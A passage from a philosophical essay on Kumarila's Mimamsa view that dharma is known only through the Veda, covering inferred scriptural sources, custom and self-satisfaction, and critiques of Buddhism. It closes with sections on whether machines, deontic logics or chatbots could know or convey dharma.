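The Veda itself also contains a trace of the rite. A hymn of the Atharvaveda praises a goddess called Ashtaka and includes a prayer for long life for the worshippers' descendants. The Mimamsakas took the hymn as a sign that an injunction to perform the rite also exists.

The argument has to avoid the ban on inferring dharma itself, and it does so by stopping at a sentence:

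1. People who follow the Veda keep the Ashtaka as a duty and have no worldly reason to do so;
2. therefore a Vedic injunction prescribes it;
3. that injunction makes it known that the Ashtaka is dharma.

A person can reason only as far as the second step. This reasoning also has the kind of example that the inference about heaven lacks, because anyone can observe brahmins learning the command about the agnihotra and then performing the rite. In a fragment that Yoshimizu attributes to the lost Brihattika, Kumarila says that this sort of postulation first leads to a text, and the text then conveys its meaning.

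It is hard to see what the text contributes, though. Nobody has its words, and the reasoner can describe it only as "the injunction to perform the Ashtaka", so he must know its meaning before he postulates it. Kumarila could answer that the text supplies the authority and not the information. English courts have reasoned similarly about rights of way. If people have used a path for long enough, a judge may presume that a landowner once granted the right in a deed that has since disappeared. The use of the path shows what the right is, and the presumed deed gives it legal force. But judges have admitted that the deed is usually a fiction, and an opponent would say the same of the injunction.

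### Where the missing text is

The Mimamsakas disagreed about what had happened to such texts. One suggestion was that nobody had ever recited them and each generation had inferred them afresh. Shabara compares this to a man born blind who says he remembers a colour. When asked where he learned of it, he points to another man born blind, who learned of it from a third. Shalikanatha later defended the suggestion despite this objection.

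Shabara thought that people had once recited the Vedic texts on which tradition rests and then forgotten them. Kumarila objected that this was like calling a dead man as a witness. Buddhists could just as easily say that their scriptures rested on lost parts of the Veda.

Kumarila proposes instead that the texts are scattered. Each brahmin family learns the version of the Veda that belongs to its own school, and the schools are spread across India. The sentences that support rules of daily life are dispersed among chapters about various sacrifices, and he says people are too lazy to look for them. He supposes that Manu asked reciters from other schools and wrote down the meaning in his own words. Kumarila warns that a scholar who rejects a rule for lack of a text may soon hear another school recite one, and asks what the scholar's face will look like then.

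He adds that even the familiar parts of the Veda exist only in memory when nobody is reciting them, so a text that Manu remembered for its meaning has no less standing than one that a priest remembers word for word. But he overlooks that a priest can recite his text on request and be corrected by other priests who know it. Nobody can check Manu's summary this way without finding the original.

### Conflict and greed

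The inference to a Vedic text fails in two cases, one of which is when a smriti rule conflicts with the Veda people have. According to aphorism 1.3.3, they should disregard such a rule. Shabara's example is a rule that a certain wooden post must be completely covered with cloth during a sacrifice. A Vedic text tells the singer to touch that post while he sings, which he can't do if it is completely covered, so there are no grounds for inferring a Vedic source for the rule.

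Keith reports that Prabhakara and Kumarila disagreed about such cases. Prabhakara held that a smriti loses all authority if it contradicts a Vedic passage. Kumarila's warning about other schools may explain why he would be more hesitant. If the rule about the cloth rests on a text that another school recites, then two Vedic texts conflict, and neither can simply cancel the other.

Aphorism 1.3.4 adds that a visible motive blocks the inference. Keith mentions a rule that the cloth from the sacrificial post should go to a priest. The rule need not contradict the Veda, but the priest's wish for the cloth explains it well enough, so there is no reason to postulate an injunction. Besides greed, Kumarila names delusion and mere theorising as possible origins of a false smriti.

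He describes how greedy priests invent such rules. They know that a man who has begun a sacrifice must finish it, and that he will be free of them afterwards. So during the sacrifice they keep thinking of further gifts he should give them, like labourers on a threshing floor securing their share of the grain. Because the Veda does prescribe some gifts, the sacrificer assumes these are genuine too.

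This is surprisingly frank for a defender of the priests, and a critic could use it against him. The Charvakas said that brahmins had invented rites for the dead to make a living. If so, brahmins had a visible motive for inventing the Ashtaka itself. The fees for the great sacrifices would also look suspicious, but Kumarila can answer that the known Veda prescribes them, and that a motive matters only when people have to infer the Vedic text behind a practice. He then has to assume that no priest ever managed to add a profitable sentence to the Veda itself, though his account of the trusting sacrificer makes it easier to imagine one succeeding.

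### Customs of good people

The argument for unwritten customs is the same as the one for smriti. People who perform Vedic rites also keep certain festivals as dharma, and if no worldly purpose explains the practice, it presumably has a Vedic source. Kumarila accepts many popular celebrations on this basis, including the procession with Indra's flag, the lighting of lamps in autumn and the spring festival. He finds some support in a law code that suspends Vedic recitation on festival days, and in a Vedic passage about people riding on swings at a festival.

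Kumarila limits the argument to customs of the "land of the Aryans", which Manu places between the Himalaya and the Vindhya mountains, and to those that learned people take part in as dharma. Such people also farm, trade, eat good food, sleep in soft beds and enjoy songs and gardens, but Kumarila says nobody suspects that these activities are dharma. He also ranks custom below smriti. An opponent argues that custom should rank higher because people can see its results, but Kumarila replies that trustworthy authors composed the law codes and wrote them down.

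Kumarila holds that the region where a custom is observed does not limit whom it binds. Yoshimizu discusses an opponent who thinks the injunctions behind regional festivals apply only in those regions, just as rules about how many topknots to wear apply only to particular families. Kumarila accepts that an injunction can be addressed to a family or a caste, because he thinks birth determines what kind of person someone is. Moving from the east to the north does not change this, so an injunction behind an eastern festival would apply equally to people in the north.

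Kumarila ranks smriti above custom, so a custom that conflicts with smriti is not dharma. His example is the southern custom of marrying a maternal uncle's daughter, which people elsewhere find repellent and the law codes forbid. This ruling was awkward because Arjuna, a hero of the *Mahabharata*, married Subhadra, who seemed to be Krishna's sister and therefore the daughter of Arjuna's maternal uncle. To avoid either condemning Arjuna or accepting the marriage as a precedent, Kumarila argues that Subhadra was a more distant relative of Krishna, not his sister.

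Another difficulty is that ordinary people need the learned to tell them what the scriptures require, but can recognise the learned only by their mastery of the scriptures. Yoshimizu admits that this is either circular or leads to a regress, and cites Donald Davis, a historian of Hindu law, who calls it a productive tautology. A profession can work this way, since doctors decide who is qualified to be a doctor. But nobody can check whether the learned are right about heaven in the way that patients can see whether they get better.

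### Self-satisfaction

Manu's fourth source, one's own satisfaction, looks the hardest to reconcile with the Mimamsa claim, because it seems to let each person decide for himself. An opponent in the Tantravarttika objects that satisfaction depends on habit. A sacrifice in which priests kill an animal pleases Brahmins but distresses and angers Buddhists. If both feelings revealed dharma, the sacrifice would be both right and wrong.

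Kumarila's solution is to count only the satisfaction of people formed by long study of the Veda. He compares them to a salt mine, where whatever arises is salt, and to the golden ground of Mount Meru, where whatever arises is gold. Likewise, whatever pleases a person steeped in the Veda comes from the Veda. That person's satisfaction is then evidence of what he has absorbed, much as a native speaker's sense that a sentence sounds wrong is evidence of a rule he may not be able to state.

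This preserves the claim that dharma is known only through the Veda, but it removes most of what "self-satisfaction" seemed to add as a further source. The same reasoning applies to any thorough training. A Buddhist monk's horror at a sacrifice may be just as good a guide to what his own scriptures teach, so the feeling is no more reliable than the text that formed it.

Kumarila illustrates what a learned man is like with a story about Bhishma, another hero of the *Mahabharata*. Bhishma was about to offer rice balls to his dead father when a hand wearing his father's bracelet came up out of the ground. He almost put the offering into the hand, but then remembered the scriptural rule that it should be placed on the grass, and put it there. The story illustrates obedience well, but Bhishma's first impulse was wrong despite his learning, and he corrected it by remembering a rule.

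Kumarila also quotes for support a line from Kalidasa's play *Shakuntala*, in which a king says that good people can rely on their inner promptings in cases of doubt. The king has just fallen in love with Shakuntala and wonders whether her class allows him to marry her, which it does. He is still an odd authority to cite, since people often think something is permissible because they badly want it.

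In practice, the fourth source, self-satisfaction, has a very limited role. According to Davis, Hindu law generally allows people to rely on it only when several options are open, no other source settles the matter, and the person deciding is beyond reproach.

### Why Manu counts and the Buddha does not

Manu and the Buddha were both human teachers, so on Kumarila's view neither could have discovered dharma unaided. The community's trust in Manu does not distinguish him from the Buddha either, because Kumarila knew that Buddhists also cited powerful supporters, ancestors who had followed their teaching and its acceptance in other lands.

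Some of Kumarila's objections concern the Buddha's conduct. The Buddha was born a Kshatriya, a member of the ruling and warrior class, but he taught and accepted gifts, which were privileges of brahmins. Kumarila asks how a man who had abandoned his own dharma could be trusted to teach dharma correctly. Buddhists praised the Buddha's compassion in taking this fault upon himself to help people whom brahmins would not teach. Kumarila quotes a half-verse in which the speaker asks that the evils of a dark age fall on him so that the world may be freed, and he treats it as a boast about breaking the rules.

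The objection about class applies to Manu as well as the Buddha, because traditional stories make Manu a king. Kumarila's commentator Someshvara noticed this and replied that the Veda endorses Manu, which is also Kumarila's main argument. One of the Veda's Brahmanas describes whatever Manu said as medicine, while no Vedic text mentions the Buddha. Kumarila adds that Buddhist teaching is not among the recognised fields of study listed in the Chandogya Upanishad.

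The Upanishad is older than the Buddha, so it could hardly have mentioned him. Kumarila would reject this explanation, because he thinks the Veda has no date. But he must explain how a text without a beginning can mention Manu. He turns to the Puranas, collections of myth and tradition, in which fourteen Manus appear in every world age. The Veda can then refer to a recurring figure rather than one man. This answer fits badly with his school's usual denial that the world is periodically destroyed and created again.

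The sentence about medicine comes from a passage that explains why priests should recite Manu's verses while adding wood to the sacrificial fire. Kumarila dismisses similar passages about the god Prajapati as mere praise of a rite, so he can't consistently treat this passage's praise as evidence of Manu's good character unless he explains why the cases differ.

Medhatithi, who wrote a commentary on Manu, has a simpler argument, which *dharmasrotaH* reproduces in English. Buddhist texts can't rest on the Veda because their authors claim no connection with it, deny its authority, contradict it and forbid people to study it. This applies the test of aphorism 1.3.2 directly. A Vedic text could be inferred for the Ashtaka because the people who keep it also follow the Veda, which Buddhists do not. Medhatithi's test also allows for new authorities. Yoshimizu cites his remark that a person with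 the right qualities who composed a law code today could have Manu's standing for later generations.

Kumarila says that some Buddhist doctrines, such as the denial of a lasting self, do originate in the Upanishads and in explanatory passages of the Veda, which makes Medhatithi's argument harder to use. He compares the Buddhists to a delinquent son who hates his parents and won't admit where he came from. But a son's denial doesn't change his parentage, so if these doctrines come from the Veda, their teachers' refusal to say so is a poor reason to reject them.

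### Milk in a dog-skin bag

Buddhists teach people not to kill, and Kumarila accepts that the Veda also forbids harming living beings. Yet he says that non-violence learned from Buddhist scripture is useless and unreliable, like milk kept in a dog-skin bag, which makes even good milk impure and unfit to drink.

The comparison rests on an argument, though it sounds like mere disgust. He thinks Buddhists reach their precept by reasoning from the similarity between killing at a sacrifice and killing elsewhere. They therefore extend it to the sacrificial goat, which he believes the Veda's prohibition does not cover. On this view, someone who learns non-violence from them will rightly condemn the butcher but also wrongly condemn the priest, and cannot tell from the teaching that the two cases differ.

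A person can believe a correct precept without knowing that it is correct. If a stopped clock shows four o'clock and it happens to be four, someone who looks at it has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. On Kumarila's view, the Buddha had no means of knowing what leads to good or harm after death, so when his teaching happens to agree with the Veda, his followers likewise have a true belief but not knowledge.

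Kumarila's doctrine of intrinsic validity complicates his claim that a woman who hears "do not kill" from a Buddhist monk does not *know* that killing is wrong. She has a definite cognition, and the doctrine entitles her to rely on it until she finds a defeater. Kumarila has to say that the monk's source, the Buddha, is faulty and that this fault is the defeater. She can then come to know the same thing by learning it from the Veda or Manu. His claim is therefore defensible if his case against the Buddha succeeds.

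The claim that what she has learned is useless is much harder to defend. If killing leads to suffering because it breaks a prohibition, a woman who never kills has not broken it, whoever persuaded her. A patient who avoids a poisonous plant out of superstition is as safe as one who avoids it after reading a book on botany. Kumarila could say that her precept may later lead her to refuse a sacrifice she ought to support, but that would show that the precept is unreliable rather than useless.

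### Whether the claim can still be refuted

No custom or law code could count against the Mimamsa claim, because the Mimamsaka has a reply whenever a critic points to a duty that people know from another source. If a known Vedic text supports the duty, it is not a counterexample. If no such text is known, the Mimamsaka can infer one. If the supposed duty conflicts with the Veda or serves somebody's interests, he can deny that it is a duty.

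Kumarila's theory of scattered texts is slightly more open to refutation than Shabara's theory of forgotten ones. Someone could in principle learn the Veda of every school and find no injunction to perform the Ashtaka. Kumarila could not then reply that the text had been lost, because he had rejected that answer on the ground that it would help the Buddhists too. Nobody in his time was likely to complete such a search, and it is impossible now because many schools have died out.

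The history of the law codes gives a better reason for doubt. Yoshimizu points out that the codes appeared centuries after the Veda and deal mainly with life in society, so their rules probably do not come from lost ritual texts. In early works on dharma, "smriti" could mean the recollection of unwritten customs. Apastamba, an early author, listed the Veda as a source after the agreement of people who know dharma. The idea that every rule recalled a Vedic text seems to have developed later.

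This evidence also shows a gap in Kumarila's elimination. He considered whether Manu had been mistaken, dishonest, specially informed or instructed by somebody else. He did not separately consider that a custom might have grown up gradually, without anyone deciding on it, and that Manu recorded what respectable people did. He would probably call this a kind of mistake and reject it because people trust Manu, but people can trust an honest man who has misunderstood where a custom came from.

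A critic can still challenge the claim that only the Veda reveals dharma by attacking its premises, for instance by showing that a person could know dharma unaided. Kumarila assumed that nobody could when he denied that Manu had discovered the value of the Ashtaka himself. The inferred texts therefore depend on the claim and provide no evidence for it, however many customs the Mimamsakas use them to explain.

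## Whether a machine that infers could discover dharma

Kumarila denied that Manu, the Buddha or anybody else could discover dharma unaided. A critic might reply that he ruled out only people, and that a computer can examine more observations than any sage and reason about them for longer. The classical authors never considered such a machine, so a modern reader has to work out from their premises whether it could discover dharma, and they might not have accepted every step of that reasoning.

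Whether a machine could discover dharma by inference depends largely on what it has to work with. It might have observations but no scripture, the text of the Veda, or, like a chatbot, whatever people have written about dharma.

### Observations without scripture

Suppose a machine had recordings of every sacrifice, harvest, illness and death for a thousand years, but no text that mentioned dharma. It could infer much more than a king's officials could from their records, and could probably determine whether rain follows the Kariri sacrifice more often than chance would explain. But no recording would show anyone arriving in heaven, so the machine would have no example from which to learn which acts lead there.

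Greater intelligence would not fill this gap. In 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The reasoning was impressive, but the definitions and axioms of algebra were enough to refute the conjecture. No definition of curds or fire settles where a sacrificer goes when he dies. The machine lacks a premise about heaven and cannot derive one from other premises, however well it reasons. Tao also noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, whereas a machine that guessed correctly about heaven could not show that it had.

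Kumarila said that a faculty improves only within its own range, but machines can have senses that people lack. A radio telescope is not an improved eye, and perhaps engineers could build a detector for dharma. They would normally test a new detector on things they already knew about, and here they would need the Veda to know which acts to test it on. This problem is not decisive, because Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing before anybody knew about X-rays. He could then put things in front of the screen and see what changed. If a detector lit up during the agnihotra, the engineers could vary the offering in the same way, but they would learn only what makes the detector light up, not whether the sacrificer reaches heaven.

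*Pramana* (2026) describes the further training of language models on a six-phase reasoning method adapted from Navya-Nyaya, the "New Logic" of the later Nyaya school. The method requires a concrete example to support abstract reasoning. A model that followed it faithfully would get stuck on the agnihotra at the same step as a person would, because neither can cite an observed case of the offering leading to heaven.

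Nyaya premises would still let the observing machine conclude more than Kumarila's do. It could use Udayana's argument about pots to infer that the world has a maker. Shah's *Indian Logic Part 02* reports Jayanta's Nyaya view that God perceives religious duty directly. The machine might therefore infer that someone knows dharma, but still not learn what dharma requires.

Dharmakirti's premises would let the machine discover the most. He thought reasoning could establish the four noble truths, starting from the impermanence of everything that exists, so the machine would not need scripture for them. Better reasoning would help here, because much of the dispute is about whether his proofs are valid. If they are, the machine could discover a means to the highest good, which is how Kumarila describes dharma. It still could not work out which gift leads to which rebirth, since Dharmakirti placed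 such details beyond ordinary inference.

### Reasoning from the Veda

A machine that has the sentence "one who desires heaven should perform the agnihotra" and understands Sanskrit no longer faces Kumarila's obstacle, because it has a premise about heaven. It still has a great deal of reasoning to do.

The Mimamsakas did this reasoning with rules of interpretation called *nyayas*. *Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions* (Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi 2025) discusses the rule that a command must convey something new. Because of this rule, the Mimamsakas read "One should eat the five five-nailed animals" as a prohibition on eating any other animal. People are already inclined to eat meat, so an order to eat these animals would convey nothing new.

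Such rules look well suited to a machine. In a chapter of Maas and Cerulli's *Suhṛdayasaṃhitā* (2024), Freschi explains that the Mimamsakas avoided open-ended results because they wanted a reading of the Veda that did not depend on an interpreter's whims. Van Berkel and colleagues contrast this with reasoning about the Talmud, which relies on a rabbi to apply it. Programming the rules is difficult, however, because the Mimamsakas never listed their rules about duties, so modern scholars have to extract them from the cases in which the Mimamsakas used them.

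Several books of the Mimamsa Sutra concern the transfer of details from one rite to another. The Veda gives full instructions for the new-moon and full-moon sacrifices, but for many other offerings it names little more than a god, a substance and a result. The interpreter fills in the rest as follows:

1. He looks for a fully described rite that resembles the short one, for example in its substance or its god, and takes it as the model.
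2. He carries over the model's procedure, such as husking the grain.
3. He changes whatever no longer fits. Where the priest names Agni in the model, he names Surya, the sun god, in an offering to Surya.
4. He drops any step that would have no purpose. One rite uses small pieces of gold instead of grain, and the priest does not husk them because gold has no husk. (He does cook them, because the text tells him to.)

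A machine could probably do this wherever the resemblance is clear. It would then work out that a priest should husk the grain for Surya, although no sentence says so. Kumarila would say that scripture, rather than inference, is the real means of knowledge here, as he does of any inference that rests on scripture. Van Berkel and colleagues similarly say that logic cannot derive new Vedic commands, because the Mimamsakas regarded the existing ones as complete and unchangeable.

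### The logic of 2017 and its successors

Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues (2017), in *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic*, made an early attempt to turn part of this reasoning into a formal system, which they had first presented in 2015. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation. Their system has an operator O(φ/θ), "φ is obligatory given θ", and an operator □φ, "necessarily φ", for connections that are not accidental. It has three axioms about obligation:

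1. (□(φ → ψ) ∧ O(φ/θ)) → O(ψ/θ). If doing φ requires doing ψ, then a duty to do φ is also a duty to do ψ.
2. □(ψ → ¬φ) → ¬(O(φ/θ) ∧ O(ψ/θ)). Two acts that exclude each other cannot both be obligatory under the same condition.
3. (□(ψ ↔ θ) ∧ O(φ/ψ)) → O(φ/θ). If two conditions always hold together, a duty under one is a duty under the other.

Each axiom comes from a principle in a Mimamsa text. The axiom about exclusive acts formalises the "principle of the half-hen", that nobody can cook half a hen and keep the other half for laying eggs. The axiom about equivalent conditions comes from Shabara's discussion of who is eligible to sacrifice. The logicians had to borrow a standard modern system for □, because the Mimamsakas did not distinguish necessity from certainty.

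Ciabattoni and colleagues tested their logic on the Shyena, the rite for killing an enemy. They wrote the rule against harm as O(¬harm/⊤), where ⊤ means "in any case", and the command as O(shyena/desire to harm an enemy). They added that performing the Shyena harms the enemy and that harming him harms a living being. In the simplest deontic logic, these statements contradict each other. They proved, by searching every possible derivation, that no contradiction follows in their logic. They also described a situation in which a man has no wish to harm anyone and harms nobody, so he breaks no command. They think this is what Prabhakara meant when he said that the Veda makes the Shyena obligatory without impelling anyone to perform it.

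The logic avoids the contradiction because the two obligations hold under different conditions, so the half-hen axiom does not apply to them. But one would expect a duty that holds in any case to hold for a man who hates his enemy too. The logic has to block that inference, because otherwise he would have a duty not to harm and a duty to perform the Shyena under the same condition, and the contradiction would return. The logic also doesn't settle what he should do, since he breaks the rule against harm if he performs the rite and disobeys the command if he doesn't.

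Later versions by the same group deal with some of this. Van Berkel and colleagues introduced a separate operator for prohibitions, because obeying a prohibition only avoids a penalty, while fulfilling a duty not to act earns a reward. In their logic for Kumarila, the man can skip the Shyena because it is an elective rite. In their logic for Prabhakara, wanting to kill amounts to having decided to kill, so the duty to perform the Shyena takes effect only after the man has done wrong.

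The axiom about what an act requires also has an odd consequence. Anyone who offers curds also "offers curds or eats dog's meat", so a man who ought to offer curds ought to offer curds or eat dog's meat. This is a version of Ross's paradox, one of six puzzles from modern deontic logic on which van Berkel and colleagues tested their systems. Their logics for Prabhakara and Kumarila solve most of the six, and their logic for Mandana solves them all. Mandana's logic avoids Ross's paradox because it treats a command as a statement that an act is enough to bring about a result, and offering curds can be enough when "offering curds or eating dog's meat" is not.

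The 2025 paper by Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi adds permissions. For the Mimamsakas, a permission is always an exception to an earlier prohibition or negative duty, and not acting on it is better. For example, a man may eat meat in certain circumstances, but he earns merit by refraining.

The group also hopes to use this work in designing machines. The 2017 paper mentions a self-driving car that cannot avoid harming somebody and needs instructions for the least bad outcome. In the conference talk *Normative Reasoning*, Ciabattoni (2024) described preliminary ideas for autonomous agents that respect legal, social and ethical norms. Such an agent could work out what its norms require, but somebody would have to supply them, just as somebody has to give the ritual machine the Veda.

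### A chatbot and two parrots

A chatbot is trained on hymns, law codes, Buddhist sermons and online arguments. If it tells a user that he should perform the agnihotra, it is unclear whether he has received testimony, a report of what people think, or neither.

Sanskrit authors discussed a similar case, a parrot that repeats human sentences. Chateerjee reports the Vedanta argument that a parrot can say "who comes" without intending anything, and listeners still understand the words, so understanding a sentence cannot depend on what a speaker intends. Nandi, in *Sahrdayaloka Part 01*, gives the Nyaya replies that the parrot's words carry the intention of the person it copied, or that God's will supplies the intention. The Vedantins and Mimamsakas objected that not everybody believes in God, though nonbelievers can presumably understand the parrot too. Both schools held that words convey their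 meaning by their own power.

On that account, a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful without a speaker. In a philosophy blog discussion, *some thoughts on the terms sabda and testimony*, Freschi (2017) prefers to translate *shabda* as "linguistic communication" because testimony unavoidably involves a speaker. A chatbot's answer could then be *shabda* without being testimony.

A listener can understand an answer without learning anything from it. Das (2021), in *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck*, describes a harder case, in which a parrot hidden behind a door strings words together at random. In the voice of the listener's friend, it happens to say "There is a pot in the next room", and there is one. Early Nyaya philosophers held that knowledge must come from causes that could not have led to a mistake, so for them the listener's belief is true only by luck and is not knowledge. Das argues that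 the fourteenth-century philosopher Gangesha would count it as knowledge, because he thought that more distant causes, such as whether the speaker knew about the pot, do not matter. Other modern interpreters read Gangesha differently.

A chatbot is unlike either parrot, since it neither copies a single speaker nor chooses words at random. The Buddhist theory probably describes it best. According to *Indian Philosophy*, Buddhists held that when a person says hundreds of elephants are dancing on a fingertip, his words are evidence of the idea in his mind, not of anything about elephants. A chatbot's sentence about heaven would similarly be evidence of what the people who wrote its training texts had in mind, but rather poor evidence, because it may combine the ideas of people who disagreed.

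Kumarila would ask where the people whose writing a chatbot learned from got their information. A chatbot that accurately passes on what people have written about heaven adds nothing to what they knew, like a blind man repeating what other blind men have told him about a colour. No one could defend its sentences as authorless either. Perhaps nobody composed a particular answer, but it began to exist on a particular day, and its causes include the writings of people who were greedy, angry or drunk.

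The case is different if the chatbot reproduces a Vedic command word for word. A pupil can recite the Veda's words without knowing anything about heaven, so the chatbot might pass the command on as well as he does. Kumarila would probably object to the method, since in the Tantravarttika he rejects knowledge of dharma from a Veda learned improperly, such as from a written copy. But by his own theory the command would mean the same thing.

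The rules of interpretation seem poorly suited to turning the rest of the training material into a consistent guide. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi point out that the rules work only on a closed body of text, because in a continuing conversation new information can always change how people should understand what came before. The rules also assume that the text never contradicts itself, which is not true of a collection that includes both the command to sacrifice a goat and the Buddhist case against it.

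Nyaya could more easily accept a machine's testimony in principle, because it doesn't require a trustworthy speaker to be learned or good. A chatbot that had given correct directions many times could resemble the robber who is honest for once, if we ignore the requirement that a speaker want to tell the truth. To be trustworthy about heaven, the chatbot would also need a source that knew about heaven, and it would have to keep that source's statements separate from everyone else's.

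### The Balinese audit

Dana and Adnyana (2026), in *Uncovering Algorithmic Avidyā in Generative AI*, tested a chatbot against the four means of knowledge that Nyaya recognises, which Balinese Hindus also use. (*Avidya* means "ignorance".) The chatbot, Gita-GPT, answers religious questions with quotations from the *Bhagavad Gita*, a dialogue in the *Mahabharata*. They asked it fifteen deliberately difficult questions and compared its answers with authoritative Balinese texts and village law. An answer could pass, fail or be graded "mixed", though their tables contain no mixed grades.

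| Means of knowledge | Examples of topics | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | caste, conflicting scriptures | 3 | 1 |
| Perception | blood, death and temple purity | 0 | 3 |
| Comparison | virtual worship, recycled holy water | 0 | 4 |
| Inference | animal sacrifice, karma | 0 | 4 |

One answer, about online bullying as a form of karma, appears under both comparison and inference, so the tables cover fourteen different cases.

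Gita-GPT failed most plainly when it was asked for the first verse of chapter 19 of the *Gita*, which has only eighteen chapters. It presented a real verse from chapter 2 as the opening of chapter 19. It also told a surgeon with blood on his clothes that he could enter a temple if his heart was pure, though Balinese rules forbid this, and it approved treated wastewater as holy water if the user was sincere.

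When Manu's law code conflicted with a Balinese text, Gita-GPT advised the user to follow his conscience. This advice counts as a pass in the table but as a fatal failure in the discussion. Kumarila would have agreed with the discussion, since he trusted inner satisfaction as a guide only in people steeped in the Veda.

Dana and Adnyana classify the surgeon's case as a failure of perception, because a chatbot has no senses. But a visitor with good eyesight couldn't see that blood defiles a temple either. Somebody would have to tell him, or he would have to read it in a text such as the *Lontar Kramapura*, which Dana and Adnyana cite for the rule. On Mimamsa premises, the chatbot's failure was one of testimony, and giving it senses would not have fixed it.

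They conclude that generative AI is fundamentally incapable of conveying sacred knowledge. Fifteen questions to one chatbot are far too little evidence for that, especially when many of the failures came from not knowing local rules that a developer could add. Their test also measures agreement with Balinese authorities, which is sensible for a guide to Balinese temples but can't show whether the authorities themselves know dharma. The invented chapter is more damaging, because it is an error by anybody's standard. It gives users evidence that the source is faulty, which Kumarila counts as a defeater.

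### Whether a knower must be conscious

Das explains that for Nyaya philosophers, an episode of knowledge is a conscious experience or thought. On this view, a machine without awareness never knows anything, even if everything it prints is true.

A machine that interprets the Veda could still be a means of knowledge for somebody else. In a passage that Das translates, Jayanta says that a means of knowledge is the whole collection of causes that produces a true and doubt-free awareness, and that this collection "may or may not have the nature of an awareness". A lamp helps a woman see a jar without seeing anything itself. The machine could likewise help a priest learn that he should husk the grain for Surya.

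Kumarila's doctrine of intrinsic validity leads to a similar result, because it applies to awareness, which a line of text on a screen does not have. The presumption of validity therefore belongs to the reader's understanding of the line, and that understanding loses the presumption if he learns that the machine makes up chapters.

Vedic commands also specify whom they apply to, often by what those people want. A machine that wants nothing is not "one who desires heaven", so the agnihotra would not be its duty even if it understood the command perfectly. For Kumarila, it would still be true that the rite leads to heaven, whoever reports it. The machine's lack of desire matters more for Prabhakara, who held that a command makes the hearer aware that he himself is bound.
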